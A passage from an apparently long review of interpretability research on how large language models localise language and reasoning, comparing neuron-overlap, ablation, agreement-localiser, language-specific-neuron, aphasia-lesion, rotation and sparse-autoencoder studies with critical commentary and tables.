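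In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. This suggests that the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning depend on the model's ability to do the tasks. Han and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, since their standardised effect size is 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the others.

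This comparison is less helpful for the division between language and reasoning, because GPT-2 showed that division too, even though it couldn't reason. Han and colleagues can reply that language is the one domain GPT-2 has mastered, so it is the one they would expect to find organised. But the division could equally come from differences between the grammar questions and the other prompts, and the GPT-2 result can't distinguish the two explanations.

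In a second control, which addresses wording more directly, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts for each pair of tasks were, using four methods that ranged from counting shared words to comparing sentence meanings with a neural network. They grouped the tasks by each measure and checked how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78, while groups based on the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap in a regression that accounted for prompt similarity, though the effect was weakest when similarity was measured with the neural network.

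These measures cover only the prompts, not the answers. The answer is a number in nearly all the arithmetic tasks and a form of a noun or verb in most of the language tasks. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the token just before the answer, where a neuron that raises the probability of numbers in general could matter for every sum but for no grammar task. Some of the overlap within domains might therefore arise because the tasks share a kind of answer. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same possible answers would help to show how much.

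### What the ablation leaves untouched

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced each language neuron's value with the one it had on the alternative version of the task that the model was performing, rather than switching the neuron off. The loss of under half a point on other domains therefore doesn't show that the models can reason without their language neurons, so it may not solve the text-only problem.

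The experiment replaces a neuron's value on one problem with its value on the other, so it can detect only neurons whose values differ between the two. Language neurons would rarely differ in this way between two sums. For example, the problem "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals" is paired with an alternative that begins with "two hundred" instead. A neuron that helps the model to recognise English number words, or to understand "plus", may well have the same value on both. If that value is 3.0, the experiment replaces 3.0 with 3.0, and the score would not change even if the neuron were indispensable for arithmetic in words.

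In a better test, reported in the study's supplement, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using either the mean or zero as the replacement value. Neither value depends on the alternative problem.

| Replacement value | Language neurons: loss on other language tasks | Language neurons: loss on other domains | Other domains' neurons: loss on language |
|---|---|---|---|
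| Value on alternative input | 19.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Mean | 6.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Zero | 8.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

Zeroing the language neurons removes whatever they contribute to a sum, including anything that is the same in both versions. The other domains still lose only 0.7 points, so the objection fails for these neurons. The loss on language is less than half as large as when the neurons were given values from the alternative input, because those values push the model towards the wrong answer, while zeroing only removes information.

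However, the choice of neurons has the same limitation as the replacement values did, and zeroing can't fix that. Han and colleagues found the agreement neurons by comparing "The actresses stand" with "The actress stands". A neuron that helped to parse every English sentence would have a similar value on both and score near zero, so they would never have ablated it. The results therefore separate reasoning from the neurons behind particular grammatical and lexical choices, such as singular or plural. They don't show whether reasoning depends on the neurons used to understand sentences in general, where one would most expect language and reasoning to share neurons.

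In a small demonstration with only one question, Han and colleagues disabled a much larger share of neurons. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a whole domain while it wrote its answer. Without its language neurons, the model made errors of grammar and word form, but it still understood the question and correctly concluded that the heated band would pull back more weakly. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

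A fuller test would first contrast sentences with non-words to select neurons that respond to language in general. It would then zero those neurons in the same six models and compare the losses on "132 - 129 =" with those on the same problem written in words. This would help to distinguish a failure to read from a failure to calculate. Han and colleagues already have arithmetic tasks in both forms.

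### Why the two studies disagree about overlap

The two studies' figures for overlap between language tasks are closer than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues report 9.9%, which is lower than the 15% median that led Hanna and colleagues to doubt that a unified language network exists. Neither study found two typical language tasks sharing more than about a quarter of their units. They disagree mainly about how much language shares with everything else, for which Han and colleagues report 1.0% and Hanna and colleagues report 11%.

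The number of units each study selected probably explains much of this. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with different cutoffs. The next table converts their results into shared fractions.

| Neurons selected per task | Shared within a domain | Shared between domains | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

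With the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them, close to the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the units differ, but a plausible explanation is that the few neurons with the largest effects are specific to a domain, while many domains share the long list of weaker ones. Hanna and colleagues had to go further down the list because they required each circuit to recover 85% of performance, while Han and colleagues stopped at the top 0.1% regardless of how much performance those neurons could support.

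Replacing the values of more neurons also makes the damage less specific to one domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, doing this to the top 5% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in that domain and by 16.6 points in the others. These figures are averages over all four domains, so language may still be more separate than the rest at that cutoff.

The amount of sharing a study finds also depends on the kind of unit it examines. An edge between two MLP blocks can serve both agreement and arithmetic even if the two tasks depend on different neurons inside the blocks, so a graph of edges will tend to show more sharing than a comparison of neurons. The finer circuits that Hanna and colleagues built don't show whether the tasks share neurons, because they consist of coordinates of each component's output, and many MLP neurons contribute to each coordinate. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns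 of Large Language Models through module communities*, which links cognitive skills to groups of a model's modules, reports an intermediate result, with distinct clusters of modules that have different patterns of skills but no highly localised specialisation.

The language tasks that Han and colleagues used make language look more unified. Five of the eight tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural, and three of those five test the same rule, that a determiner must match its noun ("this hat", "those hats"). As a result, both tasks involve grammatical number in 10 of the 28 possible pairs. Hanna and colleagues used five formal tasks, and only agreement and the wug test involve grammatical number, so only one of the 10 possible pairs shares it.

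Model size is the least convincing explanation. Hanna and colleagues stopped at eight billion parameters because their method needs too much memory for larger models, and Han and colleagues started at 24 billion, so they tested no models of the same size. But among the six larger models, separation doesn't increase steadily with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them is 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 4.8 and 5.9 in the two models with 32 billion, 3.5 at 70 billion, 4.1 at 72 billion and 4.3 at 123 billion.

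## Divisions within language: grammatical phenomena and individual languages

The limited overlap between language tasks is evidence against the claim that the same units serve all of language, but Hanna and colleagues tested only five tasks and Han and colleagues tested only eight. BLiMP's 67 paradigms cover grammar more thoroughly, and similar collections in other languages let researchers test whether a model uses the same units for Russian as for English.

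### One localiser for each paradigm

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a separate localiser for each of the 67 paradigms in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each localiser selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose activity was most reliably higher on grammatical sentences than on their ungrammatical partners. They measured overlap as the share of one set that also appears in another set of equal size. Chance overlap is therefore 1%, and the figures are larger than Jaccard scores for the same sets would be.

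The coordinates found using two halves of the same paradigm overlapped by 63% to 95%. Those found with BLiMP's template sentences also overlapped significantly with those found using three other test collections, one of which contains naturalistic sentences. The localiser is therefore stable for any one rule. However, the average loss of accuracy after removing a paradigm's own coordinates shows that this stability does not establish how much a model depends on them.

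| Model | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |

Gemma and Mistral account for almost two thirds of the overall average loss of 7.61 points. The other five models lose 3.9 points on average, and DeepSeek loses less than 1.68 points, the average loss from random sets. Removing the coordinates also did not cause significantly larger losses in paradigms with more stable coordinates. A coordinate can evidently respond very regularly to a grammatical rule and still have little effect on performance, at least while the rest of the network is intact.

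### Agreement shares units, and most other rules do not

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared all 2,211 pairs of paradigms. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of whether a determiner matches its noun, which differ only in whether the determiner or the noun changes. Other pairs had little or no overlap. For example, a test of subject-verb agreement with a distracting noun and a test of questions that wrongly split a phrase like "what snake" had an overlap of 0.05%. That is far below chance, perhaps because the two sets of units are at different depths in the network.

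Paradigms within the same category overlapped most in three of BLiMP's 12 categories, all of which concern agreement. Pairs of determiner-noun agreement paradigms shared 69% of their coordinates on average, and pairs of subject-verb agreement paradigms shared 40%. For anaphor agreement, which matches a word like "themselves" to "girls", the figure was 23%, but this comes from BLiMP's only pair of such paradigms. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% with one another but only 6% to 8% with the rest of grammar. In other categories, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, each paradigm had a stable set of coordinates that overlapped very little with those of other paradigms in the same category, so the coordinates do not reflect the linguists' grouping.

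Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models and that the models have no generic syntax units. No coordinate in any model made the top 1% for all 67 paradigms, and the most general one, in Gemma, made it for 52. The second conclusion is less secure than these counts make it seem, because a coordinate in the top 1% for 66 paradigms but only the top 2% for the other would fail the test. Comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences also can't identify a coordinate that contributes equally to both, as a general parser might.

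The low overlaps are some evidence against the earlier concern that the localiser merely finds coordinates that track how unexpected a sentence is. If it did, the same coordinates should have topped every list.

The evidence for agreement as a category has its own weakness. Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activity at the last token, and BLiMP's determiner-noun and anaphor pairs tend to put the error at or near the end of the sentence, as in "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Some of the sharing could come from where the error falls, but not all of it, since subject-verb errors usually come earlier.

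A control experiment also suggests that many of the agreement coordinates may respond to any clash between particular words, whether in number or in meaning. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. They then ran the localiser on the resulting pairs. The coordinates it found overlapped with the agreement sets by 13.3%. That is just below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement (15.3%) and about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. The researchers take the result as evidence that the agreement coordinates mainly capture syntax, because different kinds of agreement overlap more.

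When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks instead of the residual stream, they mostly selected coordinates of MLP outputs for agreement. For rules that connect more distant words, such as those for "ever" and for questions, they mostly selected attention outputs. They suggest that MLP blocks handle local dependencies and attention handles distant ones. Attention must still be involved in agreement, since only attention can combine information about "that" and "chairs".

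All of this evidence for shared agreement units comes from measuring overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed each paradigm's coordinates and tested the effect only on that paradigm, so it remains unknown whether removing the coordinates for determiner-noun agreement would harm subject-verb agreement while sparing, for example, quantifiers. They acknowledge that further interventions are needed to establish the shared units' causal role.

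### The same rule in different languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma because it supports both. On average, the two halves of a paradigm shared 66% of their coordinates in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with 83% in English. Some kinds of agreement, though not all, were again among the most coherent categories.

The overlap across languages was much smaller. Russian agreement paradigms shared 10.0% of their coordinates with English ones, and Chinese paradigms shared 2.2%. Both figures are above chance, but the Chinese and English paradigms test different rules. Chinese verbs do not change with their subjects, so the Chinese tests cover pronouns and classifiers instead. Classifiers are words that go between a numeral and a noun and must suit the noun's meaning.

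A third collection, MultiBLiMP, tests one rule, subject-verb agreement in number, in 90 languages. Overlap in Gemma ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to 0% for pairs like Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete syntactic descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax shared more coordinates.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues infer that the model organises its syntax by how similar languages are. They may be right, but languages with similar syntax often also share ancestry, script and vocabulary. Czech and Serbo-Croatian, for example, have many similar words, which can produce the same tokens. A better test would use a pair like Turkish and Tamil, which both put the verb last but have different scripts and no established common ancestor.

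### Responding to Chinese and being competent in Chinese

The agreement localiser starts from a grammatical contrast within each language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a simpler approach, which looks for MLP neurons that are active in one language and quiet in others. They gave models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero. For each neuron, they divided its rate of activity in each language by the sum of its rates in all of them, giving shares q₁, q₂ and so on that add up to one. The neuron's score is the entropy of those shares:

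LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

The name stands for "language activation probability entropy". A low score means that one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity. Three invented neurons illustrate the score.

| Neuron | Active on Chinese tokens | Active on English tokens | Active on French tokens | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
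| C | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.51 |

Neuron C has the same score as A although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores but discarded any whose activation rate did not pass a threshold in any language. In LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5% of tokens.

This left about 23,000 neurons in that model. Six of the seven languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000 each, but English had only 836. Tang and colleagues speculate that the dominant training language needs fewer dedicated neurons. Or English may rely mostly on neurons that are also active in other languages, and their LAPE would be too high for selection.

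To test whether each language's neurons were necessary, they set those neurons to zero, asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

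Performance in each language drops most when the model loses that language's own neurons, but losing another language's neurons can also lower it. Without its Spanish neurons, for example, the model does almost as badly in French as it does without its French ones. The neurons are called "language-specific" because of when they are active, not because removing them affects only one language.

In one example from Tang and colleagues, setting the model's Simplified Chinese neurons to zero impaired its control over which script and language it wrote in more than it impaired its Chinese grammar. Asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest, the model answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English, and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's name. Most of the Chinese was well formed and close in content to the intact model's answer, though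 Tang and colleagues call the result a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese. The overlap of about 25% between the Chinese and Japanese neurons, which they attribute to shared characters, is consistent with this interpretation.

A neuron can also respond to a language that the model barely knows. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, point out that feeding a model Wikipedia text doesn't show that the model understands it. If a language is rare in the training data, the active neurons may instead process unfamiliar or noisy input. When comparing languages for translation, they therefore asked two models to translate only words that the models were known to translate correctly. The same doubt applies to the pairs with little overlap in MultiBLiMP. If Gemma handles agreement poorly in Breton,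 its "Breton agreement units" may not support agreement.

Xu and colleagues also found that related languages share more active neurons. For example, Arabic shares more with Hebrew than with Swahili. The overlaps matched linguists' classification within language families, but often did not match it between families.

### Shared weights and weights for one language

Cui, Sun and colleagues looked for both kinds of component together in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They studied six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and removed individual weights rather than units. To score the weights, they trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French separately:

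importance of a weight = |weight| × sum of |gradient| over the training steps

A weight's "core" score is the sum of its importance in the three languages. For the language-specific score, they ranked the weights within each language, then took a weight's percentile rank in the target language and subtracted the higher of its ranks in the other two. A weight at the 99th percentile for Chinese, the 60th for English and the 55th for French would score 0.39 for Chinese. They then set the top 1% of weights to zero in every layer and component.

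Removing the core weights from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is far worse than chance, since guessing evenly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000. In all three languages, classifiers became worse at recovering sentence length and syntactic structure from the model's internal activity. Across the six models, the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* fell by 60%.

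The language-specific lesions had smaller effects. Internal activity for the three languages stayed separate, and predictions of brain activity worsened most for native speakers of the lesioned language. English and French lesions affected predictions for each other's listeners more than for Chinese listeners. Cui and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone supports all three languages, with smaller specialisations built into it.

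The two kinds of lesion are not directly comparable, though. The core lesion removes the most important weights in the model, so it would be expected to do great harm. The language-specific score instead measures how much a weight's rank differs between languages. A weight at the 50th percentile for Chinese and the 5th for the other two would score 0.45, more than the weight in the first example, although it matters little for any language. Part of the contrast between large and small effects therefore comes from the scoring. Cui and colleagues concede that the core lesion may have corrupted the model in general, and they propose comparing lesions that reduce its language ability equally. They also don't report how well the models could still use each language after a language-specific lesion, so the evidence on those lesions is more about the match to brains than about competence.

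### Chinese and English in 17 models

If a model had separate units for Chinese and English, removing either set should harm that language and spare the other. An August 2026 audit, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested this in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and Chen used 32 sentences in each language to rank MLP neurons by activity multiplied by gradient. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured the rise in loss (surprisal in natural-log units, or nats) on 12 new sentences per language. In one example, removing Llama-3.1-8B's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one.

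Selectivity here is the extra harm to the targeted language. The table gives it for five of the models.

| Model | Chinese lesion: extra harm to Chinese | English lesion: extra harm to English | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was significantly positive in only five, so the full double dissociation held in those five. Wu and colleagues judge it not robust.

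This verdict may be slightly too harsh. If Chinese text were more fragile, so that any damage raised its loss by an extra nat, that nat would be added to the Chinese selectivity and subtracted from the English one, and an English lesion could look unselective when it isn't. Adding the two selectivities cancels this difference, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. But a large Chinese effect can make the sum positive without an English effect, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the loss on English text after each of the two lesions, and likewise for Chinese, would meet Shallice's requirement directly.

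The choice of neurons also affected the result. Wu and colleagues re-ranked them in nine models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. Chinese and English selectivity were then each significant in seven of the nine models. They call this a reversal, but by these counts the asymmetry only disappears. With 12 test sentences per language, neither pattern is certain. Both rankings support only the modest finding that, in most of the models, some neurons matter more for one language than for another.

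### Patterns of breakdown

Aphasia offers another way to look for divisions, because damage to different parts of the brain can impair language in different ways. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting, fragmentary and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. If a model had separate components for grammar and for coherent meaning, lesioning them separately might produce these two patterns.

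Roll and colleagues found their contrast between MLP damage (vaguer text) and attention damage (less fluent text) in all five of their models, and it remained when they left out repetition and off-topic symptoms. The contrast is small, however, with the two profiles 3.7 percentage points apart across all symptoms, or 8.1 when the lesion removed a whole matrix. The lesions also seemed to fall into finer groups, although Roll and colleagues treat this grouping as speculative. Lesions to the two attention matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to had similar effects, and so did lesions to the two that determine what it copies.

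They then scored 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech by people with and without aphasia, for the same symptoms.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank transcripts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The repetition figure is partly a product of the set-up, because the models always produced their most probable next token, which can encourage loops. The set-up less easily explains the differences in how symptoms combined. In a smaller sample that speech-language pathologists had labelled by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched one of the classical syndromes, and none of the 255 model texts did. The effects of some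 lesions resembled one type of patient more than another, but the overall pattern was quite different. Roll and colleagues infer that the syndromes reflect how the human brain is organised, rather than how any language system behaves when damaged.

Their lesions were not designed to imitate a particular syndrome. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a deliberate search for lesions that do. The researchers trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts of people retelling the Cinderella story or explaining how to make a sandwich. Besides types of aphasia and unimpaired speech, the classifier had a category for machine gibberish, because earlier lesion methods had often produced that instead. The search then had three steps:

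1. Switch off each attention head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target type of aphasia in the model's answer.
2. Switch off heads together in that order until the probability passes 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the lesion doesn't need to stay above 50%.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models, including 15 of 22 for Broca-like speech and 17 of 22 for Wernicke-like speech. Without 101 of its 1,600 attention heads, Llama-2-13B-chat told the Cinderella story only in fragments, though it still answered that it knew the story.

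The researchers conclude that separate circuits govern different language functions but are densely entangled. Their evidence for entanglement is good. Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was three times the number expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer look more Broca-like, it usually made the answer look more Wernicke-like too.

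The evidence for discrete circuits is much weaker. Damage to a grammar circuit should affect grammar whatever the topic, but when the researchers gave the lesioned models other prompts, the answers showed the targeted type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 cases. The lesions did impair language more generally, lowering the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition items from 8.5 to 4. A search that tries many combinations of heads until one answer passes a threshold will find lesions that work for that answer, much as Juola and Plunkett found dissociations in the tails of a distribution of random damage.

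Restoring single heads supports the same conclusion. Restoring one head's normal activity while the model read the prompt was enough to undo the aphasia-like answer for a median of 83% of a lesion's heads. But the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as gibberish and only 13% as unimpaired speech. The lesion seems to depend on a precise balance among damaged parts rather than on the loss of one function.

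*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also tests a method that leaves every head intact. The researchers averaged a model's residual stream over transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia, subtracted the average over transcripts from unimpaired speakers, and added a multiple of the difference to the stream while the model wrote. The vectors for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were similar, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction). Even so, the classifier labelled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the targeted type, a far higher rate than with the lesions. However, the vectors come from examples of impaired speech, so adding one may lead the model to imitate a style it has learned to represent, without removing any ability.

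## Single units or directions across many units

The aphasia vectors in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shift thousands of residual-stream coordinates in fixed proportions. Researchers call such a set of proportions a direction. A grammatical property can have its own direction without having its own unit. Whether such a property counts as localised depends on the coordinates used to describe the network.

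### One network in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a small network stores the subject's grammatical number in unit 1, as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the next layer reads it from there. Unit 2 is always 0. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees changes the values after a plural subject from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so both units carry number equally. If the next layer's weights, originally (1, 0), are rotated the same way, the layer computes 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is still 1 apart from rounding. The network gives the same output for every input, but a selectivity test now finds two selective units instead of one.

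The rotation also changes the results of ablation. Suppose unit 2 carries tense. Number (n) and tense (t) are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the network's output is random when a reading is zero.

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | n | 0.71n − 0.71t |
| Unit 2 | t | 0.71n + 0.71t |
| Accuracy on number with unit 1 set to zero | 50% | 75% |
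| Accuracy on tense with unit 1 set to zero | 100% | 75% |

The original and rotated networks compute the same thing when undamaged. Ablating unit 1 in the original coordinates destroys grammatical number and spares tense, which makes the two features look separate, but ablating unit 1 in the rotated coordinates damages both equally.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing a direction instead of a unit, which means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along that direction. Removing the number direction erases information about grammatical number and leaves information about tense intact in either set of coordinates, but the experimenter has to find that direction first.

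### Do a model's own axes matter?

For MLP neurons, the nonlinear function rules out this freedom to rotate the axes. For example, a function that replaces negative values with 0 turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the result. Researchers therefore say that MLP neurons have a privileged basis, or set of axes.

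There is less reason to expect preferred axes in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotation showed. But *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points to two things that treat the stream's coordinates separately. The rescaling step often multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the update size for each weight individually. A stream with no preferred axes before training can therefore acquire some, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports.

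De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured this preference most directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared the residual streams of 12 models with up to three billion parameters to three kinds of target: the coordinates of another model, fMRI responses in the human language network, and linguistic features such as whether a BLiMP sentence is acceptable. For each target, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after random rotations, and again after searching for the rotation that gave the best match.

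The models' original axes gave consistently but only slightly higher correlations than random ones. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For all the language-responsive points in the brain scans, random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.044 to 0.037 in one experiment and from 0.047 to 0.036 in the other. The best rotation gave 0.057 and 0.067, so the original axes' gain over random ones was about a third of the best rotation's gain.

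On BLiMP, the advantage over random axes averaged only 0.018, whereas the best rotation reached a correlation of 0.78. The advantage tended to be larger for agreement and irregular forms than for rules that depend only on sentence structure. This may be partly why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found such coherent sets of coordinates for agreement, although the two studies measured different things.

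*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares nine copies of Pythia-70m that started from different random weights and finds that one copy's axes look like a random rotation of another's. But it claims this only to a first approximation, and a difference of 0.02 in correlation is a small departure from randomness, so both studies could be right.

The preference also develops late. In small Pythia models, de Varda and colleagues found almost none before training and the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia models had learned agreement by step 2,000, or roughly 4 billion tokens, so models can evidently be good at agreement before their residual axes matter much.

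This matters for localisers that select residual coordinates. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their selected coordinates with random sets of other coordinates, but not with coordinates selected in the same way from a rotated stream, and no study appears to have done so. An experimenter could rotate the stream at random, repeat the contrast between sentences and non-words, zero the top 1% of the new coordinates, and rotate the stream back. If language performance fell as much as it does when the original coordinates are zeroed, the localiser would be finding an important part of the stream, but the individual coordinates would not be special. If it fell much less, something that language depends on would be concentrated in the original coordinates. A random rotation also spreads any outlier dimension over all the coordinates, so the result would bear on the outlier objection too.

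### More features than units

In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has units by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Two units can hold three features, for example, if the directions are 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results. When only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative values recovers A. When A and B are both active, the reading for each is 0.5, which is weaker but still shows that both are active. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network loses them all. Superposition therefore works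 best when few features are active at once.

Unit 1 responds to all three features here. Setting it to zero would remove A entirely, but B and C would remain readable from unit 2. Unit 1 would therefore look dedicated to A in an ablation but unspecialised in a record of its responses.

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both plural nouns and comments in Python code. De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit can still favour one kind of information more strongly than a random mixture of units would. Polysemantic units therefore don't prove that a model's axes are arbitrary.

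### What sparse autoencoders find for grammar

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It approximates a vector of the model's activity, x, as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a learned direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. The SAE is trained to make the error small and keep most strengths at zero. It has many more features than the model has coordinates, but it uses only a few features for any one input.

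Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64 features per coordinate. They looked for the features behind subject-verb agreement using attribution patching and a more accurate variant, then tested each circuit by setting every node outside it to that node's mean activation. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of ordinary units needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, while getting the same effect with ordinary units required ablating hundreds.

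They examined one circuit in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". In one route through the circuit, features that detect the subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start or end of the relative clause help move the number to the clause's last word. This circuit overlapped considerably with the one for "The secretaries near the cars" and less with the one for simple sentences. It is only a partial account, because its 86 nodes recover 21% of the model's performance.

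The comparison of 100 with 1,500 is less impressive than it looks, because some of the nodes are error terms. Each error term is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one unit. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance dropped severely. Also, their ordinary units were coordinates of the residual stream and of block outputs, which lack the privileged basis of MLP neurons.

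Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with true MLP neurons. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. Each block computes its output from its neurons by a single matrix multiplication, so the same computation looked compact in one set of coordinates and widespread in another.

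A better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap between units and SAE features. It works like attribution patching but treats each nonlinear step as fixed while computing the gradient. With this method, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave almost perfect results on agreement. *RelP* (2025) applied the same method to Pythia-70M and also obtained more faithful neuron circuits. The advantage of SAE features over units thus depends on which units one chooses and how one ranks them.

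Arora and colleagues raise further doubts about SAEs. The reconstruction is imperfect, and in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues it left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. A larger SAE can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features "for agreement" depends partly on the SAE size the researcher chose. In what researchers call absorption, a general feature fails to respond in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for plural nouns might not respond to one common plural that has its own feature. SAEs also do not transfer directly between models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m failed on the others, although a single rotation restored most of its accuracy.

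SAE features may still reveal sharing between languages that a comparison of units would miss. According to the same survey, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found feature directions for grammatical concepts that several languages share, even in models trained mainly on English. The small overlaps between languages that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found are compatible with this, because languages could share a direction spread over many units and still differ in their top 1% of units.

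### A probe for grammaticality

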